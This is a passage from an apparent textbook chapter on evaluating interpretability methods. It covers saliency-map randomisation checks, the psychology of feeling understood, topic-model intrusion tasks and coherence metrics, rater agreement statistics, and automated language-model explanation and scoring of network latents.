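The formula for one method shows how this can happen. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the network's output F changes with the value xᵢ of pixel i. The method called gradient ⊙ input multiplies the two:

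mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

If the background of a digit consists of zeros, then mᵢ is zero there whatever the network is, so the map takes the shape of the digit from the image itself. In the textbook's example, the outline of a bird likewise stays visible in this method's maps throughout the randomisation. Maps of the gradient alone changed a great deal. So did those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, though SmoothGrad's maps came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which produces a crisp picture without a trained model.

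They also compared the maps numerically. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that, for some methods, certain metrics could tell the maps of the trained and randomised networks apart when the two looked very similar. In those cases the map contained information about the network, but a reader would have missed it. A reader who sees the digit and approves of the map is responding mostly to the image.

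A method has to pass these checks to be worth using, but passing does not guarantee that its maps are accurate. A map could change completely when the weights are randomised and still point to the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the weight check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier, by measuring the correlation between maps before and after randomisation, and found that the maps changed considerably.

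### Hypotheses that a test could refute

Although Leavitt and Morcos are critical of intuition, they want researchers to use it as the starting point for clear hypotheses that a test could refute.

By this standard, "neuron 221 responds to questions about the meaning of songs" is a good hypothesis, because it implies that sentences about air battles should activate the neuron less strongly than questions about songs do. Lists of top examples alone cannot test this, since the strongest Wikipedia sentence could have a much lower activation than the strongest Quora question. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared activations across all neurons and pairs of collections, and found that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. At least in those cases, a name based on one collection leaves out sentences that activate the neuron just as strongly. By contrast, no list of examples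 could count against the statement that a neuron "encodes something complex about language".

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to research that intervenes in a network. It finds that this research states refutable hypotheses more often than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but that the hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A claim about the cause of a model's fault would need a stable unit, interventions with predictable effects, and criteria for success and failure.

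The tests can also be flawed. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions on combinations of neurons may create interpretability illusions of their own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's technical definition. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov's group saw in practice to how the group trained and evaluated the method. Whoever is right, a test is less useful if it rejects many good explanations or accepts many bad ones.

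### The feeling of having understood

Readers who named random factors or song-title neurons presumably felt that the name fitted. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that scientists should give this feeling little weight. Trout's examples include Ptolemy, who was sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe, and Galen, who diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile. Trout grants that the feeling sometimes accompanies true explanations, as when Darwin found natural selection a very satisfying explanation of the origin of species. But Trout thinks the feeling comes largely from two psychological biases, which operate whether or not an explanation is true.

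Hindsight bias can lead people to find meaning that is not there. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. They remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened, and lower estimates for events they believed had not. Someone who explains a finding is in the same position because they already know the outcome.

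The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, people judged which causes of death were more frequent in the United States and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. Physicists and economists show the bias too, even on questions in their own fields.

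Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does most harm by making people stop looking for other explanations. With the invented latent that responds to "until" in instructions, a reader who has thought of "baking" will see all twenty top examples as confirmation. Nothing in the list would prompt them to look for the word the examples share.

Trout also points out that people normally need negative instances to learn a category. Someone learning to tell gazelles from ibis must see some animals that are not gazelles. The exception is someone who already has an accurate theory of the subject. A list of top-activating examples contains no negative instances, and its readers have no such theory of what a network's latents should be.

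The experiments that Trout cites concern forecasts and general knowledge, so applying them to scientific explanation is an inference, and applying them to latents is a further one. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on somewhat more relevant experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and co-authors, which suggest that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. It argues that scientists may well do the same. Trout reports that rigorous and repeated feedback can eliminate overconfidence, but thinks that scientists rarely get it. People who name latents could get it more easily than most, because they can check a name against new inputs.

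De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, accepted Trout's challenge and defended a pragmatic conception of understanding that does matter to knowledge. Trout replied that de Regt had overlooked the distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, however, both identify understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. So for someone inspecting a latent, the useful evidence is whether they can predict its activations, and the feeling that its name fits is at best a reason to test this.

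### The weight of an inspection

The earlier likelihood-ratio example, extended here with more invented figures, shows how large the difference can be. A latent counts as real if it responds to the same theme wherever that theme appears in the model's input, and as spurious if the theme in its top examples comes only from the text collection. In this example, 30% of a model's latents are real. As before, readers shown the top examples name a theme for 90% of the real latents and 60% of the spurious ones, a ratio of 1.5.

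Of 1,000 latents, 300 are real and 700 are spurious. Readers name a theme for 270 of the real ones and 420 of the spurious ones. The probability that a named latent is real is therefore 270/690, or 39%, only nine percentage points above the 30% for all latents.

Suppose instead that readers have to predict which new inputs will activate the latent, without seeing the activations. They succeed for 80% of the real latents and 10% of the spurious ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability that a latent is real after a success is 240/310, or 0.77. Readers succeed for fewer of the real latents in this test than in the first, but a success is much better evidence because they so rarely succeed for spurious ones.

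With the same figures, failing one test is about as informative as failing the other. A latent in which readers see no theme has a 0.10 probability of being real, and one whose activations they fail to predict has a 0.09 probability. Looking at top examples can therefore be a reasonable way to discard latents even where it is a poor way to confirm them.

In the BERT study, two annotators named 82% of random directions, which gives some idea of how often people would name spurious latents. At that rate, even if annotators named every real latent, they would name real latents only 1.22 times (1/0.82) as often as spurious ones. Learning that a latent had been named would then raise the probability that it is real from 0.30 to only 0.34. The comparison is rough, because a random direction may happen to line up with a real concept.

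Adding annotators reduces only some kinds of error. On random sentences, requiring both annotators to find a pattern cut the rate of false naming from 33% to 14%, because one annotator often imagined a pattern that the other did not see. On random directions, it cut the rate only from 91% to 82%, because the sentences in those lists did resemble one another and a second annotator noticed the same resemblance.

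Checking a latent against a second text collection can provide more evidence than adding a second reader. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of spurious latents show a theme in the first collection and a tenth of those show the same theme in the second, so 6% pass both. If 90% of real latents show their theme in the first collection and 90% of those show it again in the second, 81% pass both. Real latents are then 13.5 times as likely as spurious ones to pass both, and passing both raises the probability that a latent is real from 0.30 to 0.85.

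How much an inspection counts as evidence depends mainly on how easily a spurious latent could have passed it. Spurious latents pass less easily when readers see weak and zero activations alongside the strongest ones, when the examples come from several kinds of text, and when readers name the latent before seeing the inputs that will test the name. Researchers can estimate how many still pass by mixing in lists of examples from random directions, without telling readers which lists they are. If readers name most of those as well, their names for the actual latents are weak evidence of interpretability, however confident the readers feel.

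## Controlled tasks for human raters and the formulas built to replace them

In a controlled task, people answer a question whose answer the researcher already knows, so the researcher can compare the number of mistakes with what guessing would produce. This isn't possible when a reader looks at examples and names a theme, because there is no known correct answer. Researchers can score latents directly against the underlying factors in artificial data, where those factors are known. A newspaper archive has no list of correct topics, so Chang and colleagues made their questions from the topic models themselves.

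### Word intrusion

In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic, so it is unlikely to share the topic's theme. It also has a high probability in some other topic, so people can't spot it merely because it is rare. Among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people pick "apple". If the words have no theme, as with "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people have to guess.

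Chang and colleagues fitted three types of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to the New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, making 18 models in all. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates the mix of topics separately for every document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the mix as a random draw in which topics are nearly independent of each other, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together. The team removed proper nouns because raters in early trials had needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each ten-question job for 7 to 15 cents.

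Model precision is the share of people who pick the true intruder:

MP = (people who pick the intruder) / (people who answer)

If seven of eight people pick the intruder word, model precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Someone who guesses is right 1/6 of the time, so eight guessers would do this well about once in 41,000 tries. Three or more of them would be right about 13% of the time, so a score of 0.375 is weak evidence of a theme.

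People can agree strongly and still produce a low score. One Times topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which the model had put in the topic, so model precision was at most 1/8. The workers evidently saw a political theme in the rest of the list. Model precision therefore measures whether the model's grouping matches people's, and a single odd word can lower the score even when most of the list shares a theme.

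### Predictive fit against people's answers

Researchers had usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words of new documents. Chang and colleagues measured this on 20% of each collection, which they held back. They had each model rank the vocabulary by how likely each word was to appear in a held-back document. The words that did appear had the best average rank under CTM in five of the six comparisons, and CTM gave those words the highest likelihood in three of the six. But CTM's topics did worst with human raters, and LDA had the highest model precision in most cases.

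Across all the models, model precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. The team concluded that models with more and finer topics often gain predictive fit but lose interpretability. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes the result more cautiously, as a low correlation between predictive fit and human judgement. This is the safer reading, because the team fitted only nine models to each collection, from three related types. Even a low correlation means that predictive fit cannot replace people's answers.

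Chang and colleagues suggest a reason for CTM's scores that has little to do with coherence. CTM learns which topics go together, so an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one shown. This makes the intruder harder to spot, even if the topic's own words fit together just as well.

The team also checked whether simple properties of the words could predict model precision. It was slightly lower for words with many dictionary senses (a correlation of −0.235) and barely higher for words with similar meanings in WordNet, a lexical database (0.109).

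Their other task, topic intrusion, tests whether topics suit the documents to which the model assigns them. A person sees a document's title and first few sentences, and four topics, each shown as eight words. Three have the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share. The person picks the topic that does not belong. Since a topic's share of a document is its activation there, topic intrusion comes closer to testing the prediction claim than word intrusion does. However, it compares only the strongest topics with a weak one, so it provides little evidence about activations in between.

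The score for this task, topic log odds, penalises a wrong choice by how large a share the model gave the chosen topic. Write θ* for the true intruder's share of the document and θₛ for the share of the topic that person s picked. The score is the average over people of

ln θ* − ln θₛ

and its maximum is 0. Suppose that the intruder's share is 0.001, six people pick it, and two pick a topic with a share of 0.05. Each mistake costs ln(0.001/0.05), or −3.9, so the average is −0.98. If the model had given the intruder a share of 0.0001, the same eight answers would have scored −1.55. A model with more extreme shares can therefore score worse without any change in what people choose, which complicates comparisons between types of model.

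CTM again did worse than LDA and pLSI. Among Wikipedia articles, "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored high, while "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored low.

### Formulas that count words appearing together

Human tasks cost money and take time, and Chang and colleagues ended by suggesting that researchers might build a computational substitute. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. For words w and v,

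NPMI(w, v) = ln [P(w, v) / (P(w) P(v))] / −ln P(w, v)

Here P(w) is the probability that w appears in a short window of text, usually ten words long, from a reference collection. P(w, v) is the probability that w and v both appear in the same window.

Suppose each of two words appears in 1% of windows and both appear in 0.2%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.01%, so they occur together 20 times as often as expected by chance. NPMI is then ln 20 divided by −ln 0.002, which is 3.00/6.21, or 0.48. The score is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that appear only together, and −1 for words that never appear together. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of NPMI over all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

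Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, first used the denominator for this purpose because the numerator alone, PMI, is biased towards rare words. Raters gave top marks both to "album, band, music, release, song" and to "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI was 0.37 for the common musical words and 0.61 for the rarer biological ones, while NPMI was 0.56 and 0.59.

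The denominator reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose that two words each appear with probability p, and that a share c of the windows with one word also contain the other. Then P(w, v) = cp, and

NPMI = (ln c − ln p) / (−ln c − ln p)

The example above has c = 0.2 and p = 0.01. If the words are a hundred times rarer but each still appears with the other 20% of the time, NPMI rises from 0.48 to 0.70. For any fixed c, NPMI approaches 1 as p approaches zero. A topic made of rare words can therefore get a higher score than one made of common words, even if c is no higher.

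Another popular metric, C_V, compares a topic's top words by which other top words they appear with. For each top word, researchers list its NPMI with every top word of the topic, using windows of about 110 words. They combine these lists into one for the whole topic, then average the cosine similarity between each word's list and the combined one. (Cosine similarity is high when two lists have similar proportions.) Two words can therefore count as related even if they seldom appear together, as long as they appear with the same other words.

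### Agreement between formulas and raters

To test NPMI, Lau and colleagues reused the topics and answers from the 2009 study. They also had online workers rate, on a three-point scale, how well each topic's words went together, with an average of 8.4 ratings per topic. The table gives the correlations when NPMI is computed from a large reference collection of the same kind as the topics' source.

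| Correlation between | Wikipedia | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, averaged over each model | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NPMI and ratings, topic by topic | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Word intrusion and ratings, averaged over each model | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Word intrusion and ratings, topic by topic | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The correlations are much higher for whole models because averaging over a model's topics cancels many of the errors on single topics. However, these model-level correlations are based on only nine models per collection. If the nine were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.98. The results give some support to using NPMI to compare models of the kinds tested, but less to using it to decide whether a particular topic is interpretable, since a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only 41% of the variation in ratings.

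NPMI agreed with the average rating about as well as a single person did. One worker's ratings correlated at about 0.63 with the other workers' average. Lau and colleagues also trained a program to find intruders from statistics on which words occur together. It needed no human labels because the researchers had inserted the intruders themselves. With matching reference collections, its best version correlated with people's model precision at above 0.9 for whole models, but only around 0.6 for single topics.

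The two human tasks agreed only moderately on single topics, and two topics with high ratings but low intrusion scores show why. People rated "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder" as highly coherent when the list had no intruder, but in the intrusion task many picked "loch", one of the topic's own words. In the other case, the random intruder "village" happened to fit a topic about population and the census.

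The opposite error matters more to anyone who uses intrusion to support the naming claim. Every rater found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although the topic's rating was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. An intruder can stand out even when the other words have no theme. The false-positive rate of word intrusion is therefore higher than the probability of eight lucky guesses.

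### Neural models and rare words

After 2014, researchers built topic models out of neural networks and judged them mostly by NPMI. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed forty papers on such models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic evaluation by people. Of the papers that needed a reference collection, only 28% specified which one they used. Some neural models also start from word vectors that already contain information about which words occur together, so they could get a high NPMI without describing the collection well.

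Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, on Wikipedia and the New York Times. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the setting with the highest NPMI. Each of the six resulting models had 50 topics. They had at least fifteen online workers judge each topic by rating or word intrusion, because they calculated that the eight used in earlier studies were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

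Dirichlet-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. With human raters, Dirichlet-VAE did better on intrusion, while LDA did better on ratings. The rank correlations between NPMI and human scores for single topics ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, excluding a small reference sample that did worse. For C_V they ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. These are lower than the correlations from 2014. The earlier study used a different correlation coefficient, but Lau and colleagues thought rank correlations gave higher values on this task, so the change of statistic probably does not explain the drop.

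The team then asked how often a metric would mislead someone choosing between models. They drew two random sets of 50 from the 150 topics for a collection, treated each set as the output of a different model, and tested whether the sets differed significantly in the metric and in people's scores. They did this 1,000 times. Depending on the task and reference collection, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no matching significant difference in people's scores. For C_V, the range was 19% to 45%.

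Four topics from the Times models show where NPMI and people part:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Mean rating (1–3) | Model precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 0.96 |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 1.00 |

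The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, which constantly appear together but mean little to most people. The words in the last two are clearly related but may not often appear in the same ten-word stretch of text. Across topics, the share of workers who knew the words tended to fall as NPMI or C_V rose, with a correlation of −0.29. Workers knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70% of the time for Dirichlet-VAE. This is to be expected from the NPMI formula, which favors rare words.

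When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers of raters who did not know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose substantially. Some of its low scores had therefore reflected the raters' vocabulary rather than the quality of the topics. But NPMI and C_V still exaggerated the differences between models, so unfamiliar words explain only part of the disagreement between these metrics and the raters.

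### Specialist texts and changing vocabularies

Newspapers and encyclopaedias suit raters from the general public. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (*When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, 2026) moved the comparison to 16,917 articles from eight journals in the philosophy of science. They fitted six types of topic model, each at sizes of about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Ten philosophy undergraduates trained in the field, five working on word intrusion and five on a new task, produced nearly 4,000 annotations.

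Each intrusion question had four top words and one intruder, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also matched the intruder's frequency in the collection to that of the top words, which makes it harder to pick out just because it is rarer or more common than the others.

The C_V scores and the students' results differed most for two models that cluster documents by meaning. Top2Vec, which describes each cluster by the words closest to its centre, had the highest C_V at every size (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found its intruders least often (accuracy 0.693). BERTopic, which picks words distinctive of each cluster, had the second-lowest C_V (0.52 to 0.62) but the highest accuracy (0.900). The confidence intervals for individual models were wide, so the order of the models between these two is uncertain.

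Prouteau and colleagues then checked whether some models had received easier questions. Students were less accurate when the intruder was close in meaning to the top words, but the correlation was only −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Adjusting for it lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking of the model types unchanged. This is relevant to the objection Chang's group raised about CTM. Related intruders do make the task harder, but the effect in this collection was too small to explain the result.

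The new task, topic word mixing, tests whether topics are distinct. A student sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the questions show the top eight words of one topic. The others show the top four words from each of two topics, which the researchers chose from the model's most similar pairs. Four of the words in each question are in bold, and in the mixed questions these are the words from one topic, so the student does not have to work out the grouping.

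The matching automated metric is diversity, the number of different words among all the topics' top words divided by the number of places on the lists. If 10 topics have 10 top words each and the 100 places hold 90 different words, diversity is 0.9. Top2Vec had almost perfect diversity and also did best on word mixing, with an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of 0.800. The agreement was looser for other models, and one had lower diversity than a close variant but did better with the students. Mixing depends partly on coherence, because raters can't tell whether eight words form one group or two if neither group makes sense.

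Topics whose vocabulary changes over time pose another problem. A topic about digital technology might move from "desktop" and "software" to "smartphone" and "app", and people would still recognise one theme. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) had three annotators judge 120 such topics from two models and three collections. Across the six combinations of model and collection, the correlation between their coherence ratings and an automated coherence metric ranged from −0.256 to 0.614. Each combination had only 20 topics, and the negative correlation was not statistically significant, but validating the metric on one combination would still not have shown that it was reliable on another.

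Researchers now also use language models in place of raters. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports that NPMI and C_V remain widely used despite their known limits, and adds a language model that rates topics and looks for intruders. Stammbach and co-authors had earlier found that such ratings track people's judgements better than the conventional formulas do. Language models' judgements also need validation. Karakkaparambil James had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judge whether a topic kept its meaning over time. For one topic model, its scores correlated with people's at 0.50 to 0.72. For the other, the correlations were 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19.

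### How far raters agree

All these comparisons treat people's answers as the standard, which raises the question of how reliable the answers are. If raters disagree because of random slips, averaging over more of them solves the problem. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters when one rater has reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Noisy ratings also limit how well any metric can appear to do. If a panel's scores have reliability R, even a perfect measure of the underlying quality would be expected to correlate with them at only √R. Lau and colleagues collected extra intrusion answers for 600 topics and split each topic's raters into two groups of about ten. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for the Times, so the ceiling is about 0.87 for a panel of that size and would be slightly lower for the original panels of eight.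 Lau and colleagues' automated intruder finder reached only about 0.6, and random rater error does not explain most of its shortfall from a perfect correlation.

Percentages of agreement can mislead. In the philosophy study, students agreed 80.3% of the time on intrusion and 77.1% on mixing, which looks almost the same. But Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.688 for intrusion and 0.270 for mixing. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance,

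κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

If the percentages that Prouteau and colleagues report are the A in this formula, then C, the chance agreement, was about 37% for intrusion and 69% for mixing. When people choose between two answers and use both equally often, chance agreement is 50%. A value of 69% would mean that the students gave one answer about four times in five. The researchers attribute the low kappa to their decision to mix the most similar topics, which may be hard to tell apart.

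In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 image models and had online participants label 1,059 of these dimensions. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 images with the highest values and said whether the images shared an object or concept ("semantic"), a visual appearance ("visual"), both or neither.

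The researchers repeatedly split each dimension's raters in half and checked whether the two halves had the same majority label. The median rate of agreement was 0.77 for dimensions with the label "neither", 0.49 for "visual", 0.43 for "semantic" and 0.35 for "both". These figures understate how stable the full panel's labels are. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, an average of about six raters per dimension remained, so each half had about three, and one vote could easily change its majority.

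Raters thus agreed most that a dimension had no theme, and least on which kind of theme it had. Of those who disagreed with a majority label of "both", 44% chose "semantic" and 42% chose "visual". Together that is 86%, compared with the 67% expected if they had picked at random among the other three labels. Many of them had apparently noticed only one half of a mixed theme. When the majority label was "visual", the most common dissenting label was "neither" (43%), perhaps because some people overlook a shared texture.

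Mahner and colleagues also tested the labels against measures that involve no human judgement. They tried to predict each dimension's values for unfamiliar object categories, once from the categories' names and once from image statistics such as colour and contrast. They then ranked the dimensions that raters had called purely semantic or purely visual by how much more accurate the predictions from names were than those from image statistics. A randomly chosen semantic dimension ranked above a randomly chosen visual one 90% of the time. The labels therefore reflected a real difference across hundreds of dimensions, even though small panels often disagreed on them and any single label could easily be wrong.

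A benchmark of this kind also helps in judging automated labels. The labels that the team derived from language models' descriptions of the same images matched the human majority for 52% of dimensions. This is close to the median of 57% at which two halves of the human panel agreed with each other.

Low agreement can also mean that ratings carry almost no information about the things rated. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores statistics on a network's components and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Nine people scored its explanations for two image networks from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including faithfulness and usefulness. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the explanations, averaged 0.066 for one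 network and 0.060 for the other. Fleiss's kappa was slightly below zero for both.

The researchers argue that the raters differed in strictness rather than at random. Experts gave lower scores than beginners (3.76 against 4.17 for the first network), and 78% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters who ignored the explanations could agree as often. If they gave a 5 with probability 0.35, a 4 with 0.40, a 3 with 0.20 and a 2 with 0.05, they would agree exactly 32.5% of the time and be within one point 78.5% of the time, with an average of 4.05. The actual figures for the first network were 32.1%, 78.4% and 4.01.

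The gap between experts and beginners is also too small to account for the low correlation. Ratings spread as in this example have a variance of 0.75, and the differences between the average scores of beginners, intermediates and experts would contribute only about 0.03 of it. Individual raters may differ more than these averages do. Alternatively, the explanations may all have been about equally good, which would leave even excellent judges little to agree on. In either case, the scores cannot show which explanations are better. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging the scores of about 57 such raters.

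The experts' strictness may still be informative, because they could have noticed faults that beginners missed. To find out, researchers would need to give both groups explanations with known errors and count how many each group caught. An average over both groups would hide the difference.

### What intrusion leaves out

Word intrusion, like a list of top-activating examples, tests only the top of a latent's range. A topic whose first five words are all animals would get a perfect score even if the rest of its probability were spread over unrelated words. A model's topics can also be coherent and distinct while leaving out much of the collection. Prouteau and colleagues recommend measuring coverage automatically, since people cannot read enough documents to judge it.

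Success at intrusion also does not settle what a latent should be called. A person can reject "apple" from the list of animals by thinking of animals, farm animals or mammals. Researchers have adapted intrusion to SAE latents by using passages of text instead of words, and the same ambiguity can arise. If readers saw five top-activating passages for the invented "until" latent, all about baking, and one passage about tax law, they would all find the intruder, and the result would seem to confirm the wrong name, "baking". An intruder about baking that did not contain "until" would be a better test, but to choose it, a researcher would already have to suspect that the latent responds to "until".

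Whether people find the intruder depends on who they are. The Times topic with "bedroom" and "taxes" makes sense to anyone who knows that the paper prints property listings, but only 23% of workers found its intruder. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate topics with the people who will use them, because neither readers nor collections are generic. A latent meant to help chemists could get a low score from the general public because the raters do not know chemistry.

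Nor does word intrusion test the role claim. The invented "metals" latent would pass easily, although the model makes no use of it.

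## Language models that explain a latent and score the explanation

Chang and colleagues paid eight people to judge each topic, in models with at most 150 topics. An SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, so paying people to judge them all would be too expensive. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and then predict each neuron's activations from its explanation. The 300 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested came from this work. Most later methods keep these two steps but change the prediction task.

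### How the pipeline works

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the network under study the subject model and the model that writes the explanation the explainer. Another model, the scorer, tests the explanation. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Researchers run the subject model on a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
2. They show the explainer a sample of these passages with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what the latent responds to.
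3. They give the description to the scorer, together with other passages, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
4. They compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

The last step checks the explanation against real activations, so a fluent explanation can still get a low score. This is an advantage over free inspection, where a reader can settle on an appealing name for a latent without testing it.

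The choice of passages in step 2 affects the explanation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. For one latent, the top-activating passages produced an explanation about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the latent's whole range of activation also included "buff" and "Buffy", and so did the resulting explanation. A scorer used each explanation to sort passages into active and inactive ones, and was right 74% of the time with the first and 93% with the second.

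The result was the reverse for a latent about food. Top-activating examples produced an explanation that mentioned food and leftovers and scored 89% accuracy. Passages from the whole range of activations produced a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words of quantity, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing. On average, though, the wider sample gave better scores. Paulo and colleagues point out that this advantage would not appear if researchers scored explanations only on the strongest activations, where the narrow explanations do well.

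### Simulation scoring on five tokens

Bills and colleagues asked the scorer to simulate the neuron, which means predicting how active it is on every token of a passage. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the simulated ones sᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the two averages. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", and that the scorer reads this passage (the numbers are invented):

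| | We | won't | stop | singing | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 52, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore 52/√(48 × 62), or 0.95.

The explanation is too broad, but this passage can't reveal that. Suppose the test also includes "The bus will stop here", where the latent is inactive and the scorer again predicts 9 for "stop". The correlation over all ten tokens falls to 0.62. Researchers usually test on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, and few random passages contain any particular word, so sentences like the one about the bus rarely appear. EleutherAI concludes that simulation gives higher scores to explanations with high recall, meaning that they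 cover most of the text that activates the latent, even if they have low precision and also cover a lot of other text. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is instead too narrow, because it leaves out "won't".

OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the 2023 work that the explanations cover only a neuron's inputs. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and the simulation score would be the same either way. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the test passages, since they describe a correlation and not a mechanism.

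### The cost of scoring millions of latents

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each:

| Scoring method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
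| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires access to the probabilities the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Companies that sold access to the best closed models did not provide these probabilities, so researchers who used these models had to simulate one token at a time.

Google's Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the study, has 42 layers, so an SAE with 131,072 latents on each layer gives 5.5 million latents. At these prices, scoring their explanations by simulation, one token at a time, would cost about $1 million with Llama and $12 million with Claude, while scoring them by detection with Llama would cost about $32,000. Writing the explanations would cost far less, about $1,100 at the team's rate of $200 per million latents.

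Paulo and colleagues also had a statistical reason to simplify the task. An SAE latent is inactive in more than 99.99% of passages, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all. They argue that a good explanation should above all let a reader tell which passages activate the latent and which don't.

### What detection, fuzzing and purity measure

In detection, the scorer uses an explanation to predict whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. To measure purity, a language model rates whether each passage expresses the concept in the explanation, and researchers then check whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that express it.

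| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the latent on each token? |
| Detection | Which passages activate the latent? |
| Fuzzing | Which tokens activate the latent? |
| Purity | Does the latent respond strongly only to the concept described? |

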